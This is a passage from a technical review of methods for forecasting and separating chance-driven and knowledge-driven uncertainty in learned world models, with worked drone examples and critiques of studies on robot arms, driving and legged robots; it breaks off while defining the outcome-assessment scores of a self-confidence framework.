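Suppose the drone's sideways position changes at each step by random noise with a variance of 1 square metre, plus a constant drift. Nobody knows the drift. The networks' estimates of it average zero and have a variance of 0.01, so a typical estimate is only 0.1 metres per step. After 100 steps, the forecast variance of the position is

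network kept: 100 × 1 + 100² × 0.01 = 200

network redrawn: 100 × 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 101

Redrawing the network at each step treats the errors at different steps as independent, the same mistake as ignoring that one unmeasured wind affects all ten legs of a flight. Since the real drift is constant, the correct variance after 100 steps is 200. If the drone must be within 25 metres of its course at that point, the predicted chance of a miss is 7.7% with the kept networks and 1.3% with the redrawn ones. The two variances are almost equal after ten steps, at 11 and 10.1, but after 1,000 steps they are 11,000 and 1,010.

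Keeping the same network for each particle also lets engineers separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the law of total variance. The average variance among particles that share a network estimates the aleatoric part, which is 100 in this example. The variance between the networks' average results estimates the epistemic part, also 100. Particles whose networks are redrawn can't be grouped this way, because each has used all the networks. If 20 particles are spread evenly over five networks, each average uses only four particles, and the noise in those averages raises the expected epistemic estimate from 100 to 125.

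Forecasters who use Gaussian processes, which represent uncertainty as a distribution over possible functions, face the same problem. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, warn that established techniques often treat successive uses of the model as independent, which can understate the forecast's uncertainty. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show that earlier work on propagating uncertainty wrongly assumed this independence. One remedy is to draw a whole trajectory step by step, updating the model after each draw as if the drawn state were real data. According to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), such sampling becomes impractical over long horizons. A planning scheme in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026)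 avoids assuming independence by computing the expected return of a complete plan separately under each sampled model.

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) finds that redrawing makes forecasts too wide. This is compatible with the finding that redrawing makes them too narrow, because the paper compares forecasts with the spread of real trajectories, which is 100 in the drift example. The redrawn forecast of 101 is slightly too wide by that standard, but far too narrow as a measure of everything the forecaster does not know. In the paper's tests, the excess was much larger than 1% because model errors fed into later predictions.

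Infoprop treats the networks' predictions as noisy readings of one true distribution. It combines the readings, estimates how much of the spread comes from disagreement between the networks, and removes that part at each step. In the drift example it would forecast a variance of about 100. That suits Infoprop's purpose, which is to generate imagined flights for training a policy, because the policy should practise with the noise it will really meet. A dispatcher needs the variance of 200, because an unknown drift can take the drone off course just as noise can.

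### From trajectories to chances of success

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, used such forecasts to estimate the probability of task outcomes. They trained a world model on trajectories with random actions, so that it would work with any planner. To forecast, they had the planner choose an action at each imagined step and the model predict the next state. Counting outcomes over 100 imagined runs gave estimates such as an 83% chance that a robot arm would get a ball to its target within 15 seconds.

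The world model was a recurrent conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one network, the encoder, turns each example into a random code, z, and a second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the example from it. To forecast, engineers use only the decoder, which turns a randomly drawn z into a new example. "Conditional" means that the networks also receive context, here the states and actions so far, and "recurrent" means that they carry a memory from step to step. The forecasts need not follow a bell curve. This matters when an arm either hits a ball or misses it, because a bell curve would centre on the average of the two outcomes, which never happens.

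That model covered only aleatoric uncertainty. In the workshop paper that followed, Acharya and colleagues trained an ensemble of these autoencoders and used the same mutual-information formula as EUBRL to split the entropy of the ensemble's forecasts into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

| Condition for the robot arm | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
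| No added noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noise added to the actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| Starting states outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

As expected, aleatoric uncertainty was highest with added noise, and epistemic uncertainty was highest with unfamiliar starting states. But added noise also raised the epistemic estimate by 0.132 bits. Part of this rise may be real, because noise makes a system harder to learn, but the method may also have counted some uncertainty twice. Acharya and colleagues left that question to later work.

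### Training a model on the residuals

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to prevent the double counting. The first stage is an ensemble of M recurrent networks. Each takes the starting state and the sequence of actions and forecasts every state up to the horizon. Write y for the observed states, ŷₘ for the forecast of network m, and ȳ for the average of all M forecasts. The method defines three residuals:

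total = y − ȳ

epistemic = ŷₘ − ȳ

aleatoric = total − epistemic = y − ŷₘ

In the second stage, a conditional variational autoencoder learns the distribution of the aleatoric residuals. For each training batch, the program takes observed trajectories, picks one of the M networks at random, computes y − ŷₘ and gives the result to the autoencoder. The autoencoder returns a predicted residual, ε̂, and the loss adds up two terms over all the time steps:

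loss at step t = reconstruction error + β × KL[q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ)]

The reconstruction error measures how improbable the observed next state is under the prediction ŷₘ + ε̂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, q, is from p, the fixed distribution that codes are drawn from during forecasting. The weight β balances the two terms and helps keep the autoencoder from producing the same output every time.

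Acharya and colleagues compare ŷₘ + ε̂ with the observed states, rather than ε̂ with the computed residual, to avoid treating any single residual as the true one. For a loss that depends only on the size of the error, such as squared error, the two comparisons give the same result because (ŷₘ + ε̂) − y equals ε̂ − (y − ŷₘ).

To make a forecast, the program picks a network, computes its trajectory and adds a residual drawn from the autoencoder, and repeats this many times.

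### Why the residual is not pure chance

The method's premise is that y − ŷₘ contains only aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose two networks forecast that the drone will land with 18 and 14 points of battery reserve, and it lands with 13. The average forecast is 16, so the total residual is −3. The epistemic residuals are +2 and −2, and the aleatoric ones are −5 and −1. The aleatoric residuals have an average square of 13, while the total residual has a square of only 9. The difference of 4 is exactly the variance between the two networks. This holds for any ensemble:

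average of (y − ŷₘ)² = (y − ȳ)² + average of (ŷₘ − ȳ)²

The subtraction therefore adds the networks' disagreement to the aleatoric residual instead of removing it. Each residual still contains the error of the network that produced it.

In the drift example, noise and the networks' errors each contribute a variance of 100 after 100 steps, so the residuals have a variance of 200. Adding such a residual to the forecast of a randomly chosen network gives a variance of 300 instead of the correct 200. The autoencoder could avoid this by identifying and cancelling each network's error, but the distribution Acharya and colleagues set out to learn depends on the starting state and the actions, not on the choice of network.

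The method counts any error shared by all the networks as chance. If they all underestimate the drag on the drone, for example, their predictions agree and the epistemic residual is zero. Acharya and colleagues also concede that the autoencoder may add epistemic uncertainty, although they expect this to be smaller.

### The Pusher and drone tests

Acharya and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Pusher, a two-jointed arm has to push a ball to a target within a set time. The state has 12 numbers, including the arm's angles and the ball's position and velocity, and the two actions are the torques at the joints. They added Gaussian noise to the actions to create aleatoric uncertainty, and cut the training data to a tenth to raise the epistemic uncertainty.

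In the second simulation, a drone has to reach a location within a set time. Its state has 17 numbers, including the wind, the temperature and the battery charge, but not the mass of the payload, which differs between flights. Acharya and colleagues class the uncertainty from the hidden mass as aleatoric, although an operator could remove it by weighing the payload. Here too they limited the training data to raise the epistemic uncertainty.

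They compared the residual model with two others. The full autoencoder learns the states directly, like their 2022 world model. The Gaussian network is a single network that predicts one step at a time, like one member of a PETS ensemble. Each model forecast the chance of success in 250 scenarios per simulation. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Simulation and epistemic uncertainty | Residual model | Full autoencoder | Gaussian network |
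|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, low | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, high | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, low | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, high | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

Acharya and colleagues use the mean-squared-error form of the Brier score, so a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. All eight scores of the comparison models are worse. The Gaussian network's 0.782 is about what a forecaster would score by always being completely certain and being wrong 78% of the time.

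The Gaussian network probably fails partly because it draws fresh noise at every step. A heavy payload, like the constant drift, affects the drone in the same way throughout the flight, and independent draws average that effect away.

The residual model's Pusher scores are good by this standard, but its 0.245 for the drone with little data is only slightly better than the constant forecast's score. A constant forecast equal to the success rate would be a harder test, but Acharya and colleagues do not report how often the scenarios succeeded. That forecast would score better than 0.245 if the drone succeeded in more than 57% or fewer than 43% of the scenarios. It would beat the residual model's 0.072 on Pusher if the success rate there was above about 92% or below about 8%.

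The Pusher score is slightly better with a tenth of the data, probably by chance. Over 250 scenarios, the standard error of a score near 0.07 can be as large as 0.016, which is more than the 0.011 difference between the two scores.

These results don't establish that modelling the residual caused the improvement, because the residual model includes an ensemble, while each comparison model is a single model. The ensemble of autoencoders from the workshop paper would have been a fairer comparison. The comparison models' scores also depend heavily on the setup. In the 2022 conference paper, a similar autoencoder scored 0.119 on a noisy version of Pusher and a Gaussian network scored 0.140, about a third of their 2023 scores. A Brier score measures the quality of the complete forecast, so a model can score well even if it splits uncertainty wrongly between chance and ignorance.

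### Diffusion models and robotic world models

Newer forecasters often use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in stages until a complete trajectory remains. Because they generate all the steps together, they can represent links between early and late ones. But measuring the spread of predicted trajectories usually takes many samples, each of which must go through every stage.

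In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) estimate the spread without repeated sampling. Their module, SCOPE, does this using the curvature of the log-probability around a predicted trajectory. For a bell curve, the log-probability falls away from its peak as −x²/(2σ²), so its curvature is −1/σ². The variance is therefore 1 divided by the size of the curvature, and a sharper peak means a narrower spread. SCOPE trains a small network to predict this curvature for all time steps together, which gives a "tube" of likely positions around the trajectory. The complete forecast took about 13 milliseconds, including less than one millisecond for the tube and its calibration. Methods that draw up to 256 samples took up to seven times as long.

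Links between time steps mattered here, as they do for drift. In forecasts for 12 simulated pedestrians, the full version reached a negative log-likelihood of −60.6 (lower is better), compared with −35.2 for a version that treated time steps as independent. A simulated robot using SCOPE's tubes to cross a corridor with nine pedestrians succeeded in 93% of runs, compared with 82 to 83% with repeated sampling. Assuming that each pedestrian would keep a constant velocity did nearly as well, at 90%. In trials with a real robot arm and a person reaching nearby, SCOPE succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts and the better sampling method in 16, a difference that could be due to chance.

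The tubes cover only aleatoric uncertainty. Xue and colleagues warn that they may be miscalibrated where the training data have limited coverage. A narrow tube can therefore mean either that pedestrians reliably walk that way or that the training data contained no other paths.

World models for robots still rely on ensembles to detect epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) estimates this uncertainty from the variance among five networks' predictions, compares it with the actual forecast errors for the four-legged robot ANYmal D, and penalises uncertain transitions when training a policy.

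Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the same signal in training the world model. Early in training, long imagined trajectories consist mostly of errors, and the model learns little from them. Their program therefore ends a trajectory once the disagreement passes a threshold, though never before the fourth step. As the model improves, the trajectories lengthen automatically.

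| Training method for ANYmal D | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after a warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Stop when the networks disagree | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method used 72% less rollout computation than the 32-step method and had the lowest error over 160 steps. Training on 8 steps gave better short forecasts but the worst long ones, so an assessor should check a world model's accuracy over the full length of the mission. The five predictors in this ensemble share most of their network, so an error in the shared part would not show up as disagreement between them.

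### When to cut a forecast short

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on the number of steps. MBPO, a widely used training method, lengthens its imagined trajectories on a preset schedule. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this truncation adaptive, but Frauenknecht and colleagues and Zymla and colleagues both describe a fixed schedule. A fixed limit doesn't account for differences in forecast quality. *Acting upon Imagination* (Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica, 2021) found that for a pole balanced on a cart, some forecasts were more accurate after 19 steps than the average forecast was after one.

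Infoprop uses two limits instead. It stops an imagined trajectory when a single step is too uncertain, which suggests that the trajectory has left the conditions covered by the model's training data, or when the total uncertainty over many steps grows too large. Frauenknecht and colleagues set the first limit at the 99th percentile of the model's uncertainty on recorded data. They set the second at 100 times the 1st percentile, so a trajectory may accumulate as much uncertainty as 100 of the model's most precise predictions. For a simulated one-legged hopper, this allowed useful trajectories of up to 100 steps, while MBPO's schedule stopped at 11. On a simulated humanoid, training with Infoprop was unstable. The method assumes that the models in the ensemble have no shared bias in the region where it treats their predictions as reliable.

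In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on hardware. A small, unstable unicycle robot trained in a learned model and, after 11 minutes of real driving, raced substantially better than with a conventional predictive controller.

During a mission, the robot can also compare its forecast with what has happened so far. Remonda and colleagues started from PETS, which makes a new plan after every action, and let the robot keep its old plan while the forecast still held. They tried four tests:

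- whether the latest prediction error is no larger than is normal just after planning
- whether the new state lies within the range the model gave for it
- whether the rest of the plan, forecast again from the new state, still leads to similar states
- whether that new forecast still gives similar rewards

These tests cut computation by 20% to 80%, depending on the task, while keeping rewards acceptable. The two tests that look ahead saved the most. On the cart-pole task, the reward test kept performance fairly steady with replanning at only 9% of steps. On the half-cheetah task, performance fell sharply with replanning at fewer than 60% of steps.

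*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) applies a similar idea to a robot that packs a drawer. The robot switched to the next-best plan when uncertainty rose, which increased success from 67.5% to 74.0%, but people had to set the uncertainty threshold for each task.

Stopping an imagined flight early suits training and replanning, where a short forecast is still useful, but a forecast of a whole mission has to reach the landing. Suppose that of 1,000 imagined flights, 700 land with enough reserve, 50 land with too little, and 250 stop because the networks' predictions disagree. The success rate could be anywhere from 70%, if all the stopped flights would have failed, to 95%, if all would have succeeded, even before allowing for errors in the flights that finished. Leaving out the stopped flights gives 93%, but they met unfamiliar conditions,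 and nothing suggests that they would succeed as often as the others.

Safety methods use the cautious end of that range. In Dyna-SAuR, which Frauenknecht and colleagues review, a learned filter replaces risky actions during training and treats leaving the model's trusted region as a failure. Dyna-SAuR reduced failures a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, though it gives no strict guarantee. The filter becomes less restrictive as new data enlarge the trusted region. Test flights in the conditions where the drone's 250 forecasts stopped would narrow the range in the same way.

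## Controlled tests: can the kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

Extra test flights reduce the uncertainty in a forecast only if it comes from missing knowledge. Before paying for the flights, engineers need evidence that the "epistemic" estimate responds to missing knowledge and that the "aleatoric" estimate responds to chance.

Controlled tests change one cause of uncertainty at a time and check whether only the matching estimate responds. When the experimenter adds noise, the aleatoric estimate should rise while the epistemic estimate stays steady. Removing training data, or changing the system after training, should have the reverse effect. The other estimate must stay steady because two estimates that both tracked overall uncertainty would rise together in every test. In the robot-arm test by Acharya and colleagues, added noise raised both estimates.

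Adding noise during training complicates the test because it also makes the system harder to learn. Adding it only after training avoids this, but the noise is then an unfamiliar condition for the model.

### Estimates for learned action values

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from networks that predict the spread of returns for each action as a set of quantiles. The spread of one network's quantiles looks like a measure of chance, but it also contains that network's own errors. They therefore used two separately trained networks, A and B, whose predictions for each quantile are y_A and y_B:

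epistemic variance = ½ × average of (y_A − y_B)²

aleatoric variance = covariance of y_A and y_B

Both are computed over the quantiles. Suppose network A puts the quartiles of the drone's landing reserve at 10, 16 and 22 points, and network B puts them at 14, 16 and 18. The variances of the two sets are 24 and 2.7, which average 13.3. The covariance is 8, and the epistemic formula gives the remaining 5.3 of that average. Errors specific to one network cancel out of the covariance on average, which corrects the flaw in the residual autoencoder, but errors shared by both networks remain.

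The direct evidence that these formulas separate the two kinds of uncertainty is an illustration on a toy data set, where the epistemic estimate was small near the data and large far from it, and the aleatoric estimate followed the noise. The other experiments measured agents' behaviour. In a small grid world, a route along a cliff had an expected return of 4.8, but wind could blow the agent off, while a safe route always returned 4. Agents that penalised aleatoric uncertainty learned the safe route. The agent that used the covariance fell less often while learning than the agent that used the raw spread of quantiles, which overestimated the risk.

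Clements and colleagues' algorithm also outscored three related algorithms on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The researchers set the penalty on aleatoric uncertainty to zero for these games, so only the epistemic estimate influenced the agent's choices. The scores are therefore evidence that the epistemic estimate guides exploration well, but they don't test the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate also covers only one step of learning rather than the total return, so it would be too narrow for forecasting a whole flight.

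Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, set out four requirements:

- epistemic uncertainty falls as an agent trains longer in one environment
- an agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty learns faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty
- epistemic uncertainty is higher in environments very unlike the training environment
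- the agent that samples from its epistemic uncertainty also copes better with changed environments

The tests added four kinds of uncertainty estimate to DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values. Dropout switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its answers vary. An ensemble measures disagreement between networks. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network. An evidential network estimates how much training evidence, n, lies near the current state, and mixes its prediction with a deliberately vague starting belief. The prediction gets a weight of n/(n₀ + n), where n₀ is the weight of the starting belief, so the starting belief dominates when the state is far from the training data.

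The test environments were three small control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing a spacecraft.

| Estimate | Epistemic part fell during training | Flagged unfamiliar states well | Epistemic sampling beat aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | No | No | Yes |
| Ensemble | No | No | Yes |
| Deep kernel learning | No | Yes | No separate aleatoric estimate |
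| Evidential network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unfamiliar states in this table were pure random noise at every step, which should be about the easiest case to detect. When Charpentier and colleagues disturbed the normal environments instead, the epistemic estimates from deep kernel learning and the evidential network still rose for most disturbances, though disturbed actions were the hardest to detect.

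The four requirements do not require the aleatoric estimate to track the noise. An estimate that ignored the noise could in principle satisfy all of them, so the study tests whether epistemic estimates are useful more than whether the two kinds of uncertainty are separate.

The poor results for ensembles matter most here because most of the trajectory forecasters use them. Later theory gives a reason why disagreement between networks may not track epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that when training leads every network to the same best available prediction, their disagreement shrinks to zero, even if that prediction leaves a hidden fact unknown. In its experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed constant.

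The other reason applies when networks fit the training data exactly but the data leave part of the answer open. Their disagreement about that part then comes from their random starting weights. In the case the paper solves exactly, doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the reported epistemic variance, even though the training data are the same. A threshold on disagreement is therefore valid only for the training recipe engineers used to calibrate it.

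### A noisy sensor or a heavier load

In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether separate estimates of each kind of uncertainty lead to better decisions. A simulated robot arm had to grasp a cube and lift it. In some trials, noise corrupted the readings of the joints and the cube's position. In others, the cube was twice as heavy as in training. Noisy readings call for better measurement and a heavier cube calls for different movements, so confusing the two leads to the wrong correction.

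The aleatoric signal uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the current reading is from readings in normal operation. This distance scales each deviation by how much the readings usually vary and accounts for correlations between them. The signal turns on when the distance exceeds the 95th percentile of distances in normal operation.

The program computes the epistemic signal by comparing how the readings change after each action with the average change predicted by five networks. Sensor noise would normally spoil this comparison, so Kumar and colleagues taught the networks to ignore it by training them on both clean and noisy readings, always with the clean change as the correct answer.

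When the aleatoric signal turns on, the controller averages five new sensor readings. When the epistemic signal turns on, it reduces the action by 30%. A comparison controller uses the same two signals but does both whenever either one turns on. Each result comes from 1,000 episodes.

| Condition | Steps with aleatoric signal on | Steps with epistemic signal on | Success, original policy | Success, both repairs together | Success, separate repairs |
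|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 4.8% | under 1% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Sensor noise | 85.2% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 94.2% |
| Heavier cube | 6.1% | 12.4% | 72.4% | 70.1% | 84.2% |
| Both | 84.6% | 13.8% | 44.6% | 59.4% | 80.4% |

Each disturbance changed its own signal and left the other near its normal level. With the heavier cube, the epistemic signal was on for only 12.4% of steps because the extra mass has no effect until the arm grips the cube. With the heavier cube alone, making both repairs was worse than leaving the policy alone because the arm kept "correcting" accurate readings. When both disturbances were present, separate repairs raised success from 59.4% to 80.4%, far more than chance could explain over 1,000 episodes. The gain ranged from 16 to 25 percentage points across the settings tested, depending on how strongly the controller weakened its actions.

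The repairs were easier than they would be on a real arm. The simulator generated the five new readings from the arm's true state, with fresh noise each time, so averaging them cut the noise variance to a fifth. Averaging does not correct a constant error, such as a battery gauge that always reads five points high.

The aleatoric signal may also respond to more than noise, because it turns on for any unusual reading, and an accurate sensor gives unusual readings when the robot is somewhere new. None of the four conditions tested this case. Charpentier and colleagues also added noise to the agent's observations, but they treated it as a source of epistemic rather than aleatoric uncertainty. They wanted the epistemic estimate to rise because the agent had never met such noise in training.

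Both disturbances are sources of environment uncertainty, not planner or task uncertainty. TRIAGE shows that a controller can distinguish between two environmental causes, at least with one trained policy. Its epistemic signal requires observing the result of an action, so it can warn of trouble during a flight but cannot contribute to a forecast before take-off.

Kumar and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.048 between the two signals over 21,324 detections, in a separate experiment that tracked pedestrians in video and did not involve the robot arm. A program switched to a larger image-recognition model only when that was likely to help, which cut computation by 58.2% compared with always using the largest model. A single combined signal cut it by 44.6%. A low correlation shows that two signals are not duplicates, but two streams of random numbers would also have a low correlation.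 The table of interventions is better evidence because the experimenters knew the cause of the uncertainty.

### Deciding when to ask for advice

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) used both estimates during training. A simulated car learned to cross junctions that had no traffic lights or signs. When it was uncertain, it could follow a rule-based expert program that had full knowledge of the surrounding traffic.

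Several network heads, each trained on a different part of the car's experience, predict quantiles of the return. The program estimates epistemic uncertainty by averaging the worst outcomes each head predicts and measuring how much these averages vary between heads. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, it averages the heads' predictions and then measures the spread across the lower quantiles for the action the car intends to take. Advice starts when either estimate is high compared with its recent values.

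The best version raised the success rate on unseen junctions from 67.0% to 73.5% in fairly dense traffic and from 55.3% to 60.7% in the densest. These gains are about as large as the standard deviation between runs, and there were only three training seeds.

How long the car followed the advice seems to have mattered a great deal. In the best version, it followed the expert for five steps and then had to drive alone for at least five. When the same estimates triggered only one step of advice at a time, success was 67.3% and 52.7%, no better than without advice. Allowing advice during up to 75% of training, instead of 50%, reduced success to 64.2% and 47.1%, probably because the car came to rely on the expert.

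Because either estimate could trigger advice, the experiment cannot show that the two measured different things. It also lacks a comparison with advice given at random moments, which would show whether timing advice by the estimates works better than chance. Abouelazm and colleagues did test the aleatoric estimate alone, after training, as a signal to brake to a stop, and success in the fairly dense traffic rose from 73.5% to 76%. A mission planner should be careful with thresholds based on recent values, since after an hour in unfamiliar traffic, that level of uncertainty will count as normal.

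### Dividing measured results among task, settings, seed and episode

Experimenters can also divide the variation in actual results by source, without using the agent's own estimates. Kleuker and colleagues' study of actor-critic algorithms does this at four levels. Each task has about 64 algorithm configurations, each configuration has three or five training seeds, and each trained policy plays 50 test episodes. The study applies the law of total variance level by level. Variation between tasks is the spread of the task averages, variation between configurations is the spread of configuration averages around their task's average, and so on down to single episodes.

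On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, differences between tasks accounted for about 75% of the variance for methods that learn from one step at a time. For methods that learn from sequences of many steps, task differences accounted for 24–45%, and configuration, seed and episode accounted for the rest. On tasks with discrete actions, the pattern was reversed.

The levels map only roughly onto planner, task and environment. Configuration and seed both belong to the planner. The task level includes the environment as well as the goal, because a different task can mean a different robot in a different simulator. The episode level combines variation from starting positions, random events and any randomness in the policy's actions. The study compares configurations only within each task, so if a configuration suits one task and not another, that effect counts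 towards the configuration share.

Kleuker and colleagues warn that the shares also depend on how well a method performs, since a method that always fails varies little between seeds. In the earlier drone example, the task accounted for 71% of the variance, the planner for 11% and the wind for 18%. If the training procedure got worse, so that both policies ran out of battery on every long flight and landed with zero, the task's share would rise to 95% and the planner's would fall to 1%. An assessor who saw only the shares might conclude that training had become more consistent.

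As a check, Kleuker and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the best quarter of each method's configurations. As they expected, the configuration share shrank and the seed and episode shares grew. The pattern between tasks mostly remained.

Once a policy is installed, a dispatcher faces the variation between its episodes. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, call a policy reproducible if its returns vary little from run to run. They ran each policy 256 times under one type of noise at a time, using the same noise as in training. The noise affected the starting state, the actions, the observations, the rewards or the policy's parameters. They measured the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the returns from their median.

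The table compares two training methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. SAC is a standard actor-critic algorithm, and ES is an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy and moves it towards the changes that score well.

| Noise | SAC, mean return | SAC, MAD | ES, mean return | ES, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 7,269 | 1.70 | 5,306 | 0.31 |
| Actions | 6,752 | 119 | 4,349 | 0.87 |
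| Observations | −184 | 56 | 4,594 | 0.72 |

The ES policies were far more reproducible. To weigh this against their lower average returns, Flageat and colleagues propose a score:

score = mean return − α × MAD

The user chooses α, which sets how much average return to give up for a smaller spread. When only the starting state is noisy, α must exceed about 1,400 for ES to score higher than SAC, because SAC's typical deviation is less than two points on a return of 7,269. With noisy actions, α must exceed about 20. With noisy observations, SAC fails and ES scores higher at any α. The type of noise expected in the mission therefore matters more here than a general preference for consistency.

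The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a risky choice for safety decisions. Flageat and colleagues prefer it because a few extreme results hardly affect it, but in a safety assessment those results may be the crashes. Their opening example is a robot cook that makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. If the good breakfasts all score about the same, the MAD of the scores is close to zero. If a drone lands with 33 points of reserve on nine flights and 3 on the tenth, the MAD of its reserve is zero, although the standard deviation is 9.

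Runs with similar returns can also differ in behaviour. Flageat and colleagues measured this separately by comparing how long each of the robot's feet touched the ground across runs. People who work near a robot may care about such differences even when the score does not change.

### What counts as chance

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms are used for too many different things. Researchers use "aleatoric" both for the randomness in the process that produced the data, which is a property of the world, and for the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, which depends on the model and what it can observe. In practice they usually compute a third quantity, the average entropy of their current models' predictions. With limited data, this can be a very poor estimate of the uncertainty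 that would remain after unlimited data.

"Epistemic" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean uncertainty about a network's parameters or the uncertainty in its predictions that new data would remove. The two can differ widely because many sets of parameters may give the same predictions.

The hidden payload in the drone simulation by Acharya and colleagues illustrates the confusion. Suppose policy A flies the short route and lands with an average of 35 points of reserve with a light payload and 25 with a heavy one. Both payloads are equally likely, and gusts add a variance of 16. Without the payload's mass as an input, a model will predict a variance of 41 even after a million recorded flights, with 25 from the payload and 16 from the gusts. By the usual definition, all of it is aleatoric. If someone weighs the payload and adds its mass to the model's inputs, the aleatoric variance falls to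 16, even though the drone, the payload and the wind are the same.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead. Uncertainty is then the loss that a decision-maker expects even when choosing the best action available:

uncertainty = minimum over actions of E[loss(action, outcome)]

Uncertainty here is the expected loss of the best action under the decision-maker's present beliefs. For a numerical forecast scored by squared error, it is the variance. For a probability distribution scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, it is the entropy. The value of new data is how much they are expected to reduce this loss.

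For the drone, suppose that cancelling a flight carries a loss of 1 unit and landing with less than 20 points of reserve carries a loss of 15. If the gusts' effect follows a bell curve, the reserve falls below 20 points on 10.6% of flights with the heavy payload and almost never with the light one, or 5.3% overall. A dispatcher who doesn't know the mass should fly, with an expected loss of 0.79. A dispatcher who weighs the payload will fly the light one and cancel the heavy one, with an average loss of 0.50, so weighing is worth up to 0.29 units. If landing below 20 points carried a loss of only 5 units, the dispatcher would fly either payload and weighing would be worth nothing, although it would still cut the variance from 41 to 16.

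Defenders of the usual distinction can reply that it works once everyone agrees on a model and a set of possible measurements. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the distinction depends on the model. The paper also defines a separate class for epistemic uncertainty that only a different kind of observation can remove, such as uncertainty about the battery gauge's error. Uncertainty about the payload's mass belongs in that class if the payload can be weighed. If the payload is sealed and nobody can weigh it, treating its mass as random does not harm the forecast.

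The TRIAGE results support this reply. Kumar and colleagues fixed what counted as normal operation and which readings the controller received, and within those limits the two signals indicated the right repair. But the labels don't carry over to a study with different limits, as the conflicting treatment of noisy observations shows.

Even useful data may be too rare to help. Suppose an unknown fact about the wind behind the ridge has two equally likely values. A single flight there would reveal which is true, but only one ordinary flight in 1,000 goes that way by chance. After 100 ordinary flights, the expected uncertainty has fallen only from 1 bit to 0.90 bits. One deliberate flight there would remove all of it.

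Some problems fit neither label well. Researchers who study language-model agents have called for a further category for underspecified requests. Another problem is plain error, such as when all the networks underestimate drag. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives such errors a bias term, separate from its uncertainty terms, that measures the mismatch with an external standard. Engineers can estimate that bias only by comparing forecasts with real flights.

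## Computed self-assessments: scoring a planner on a mission before it starts

A dispatcher who has the results of 1,000 simulated flights still has to judge whether they are good enough for the mission. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence is a framework that turns such results into scores before take-off. It grew out of the 2016 work on machine self-confidence, and Israelsen and colleagues describe it most fully in the 2025 version of their paper. "Self-confidence" here means numbers that a program computes about its own planning. An evaluator, such as a dispatcher or engineer, has to supply the standard the mission must meet.

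The framework has five factors:

| Factor | What it assesses | Source of uncertainty | Full computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the planner's goals and rewards match what the user wants | Task | No |
| Model quality | Whether the planner's model matches the real world | Environment | No, only partial checks |
| Solver quality | How the planner compares with a trusted one | Planner | Yes |
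| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet the standard | All three | Yes |
| Past experience | What earlier missions reveal about this one | All three | No |

Israelsen and colleagues distinguish what a planner achieves (outcome assessment) from how it achieves it (the other four factors). The third column is not part of their framework.

### Outcome assessment

The program simulates the mission many times and records one number, z, for each run, such as the battery reserve at landing. The evaluator chooses a minimum acceptable value, z*. Then

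expected excess = average of (z − z*), counting runs below z* as zero

expected shortfall = average of (z* − z), counting runs above z* as zero

ratio = expected excess / expected shortfall

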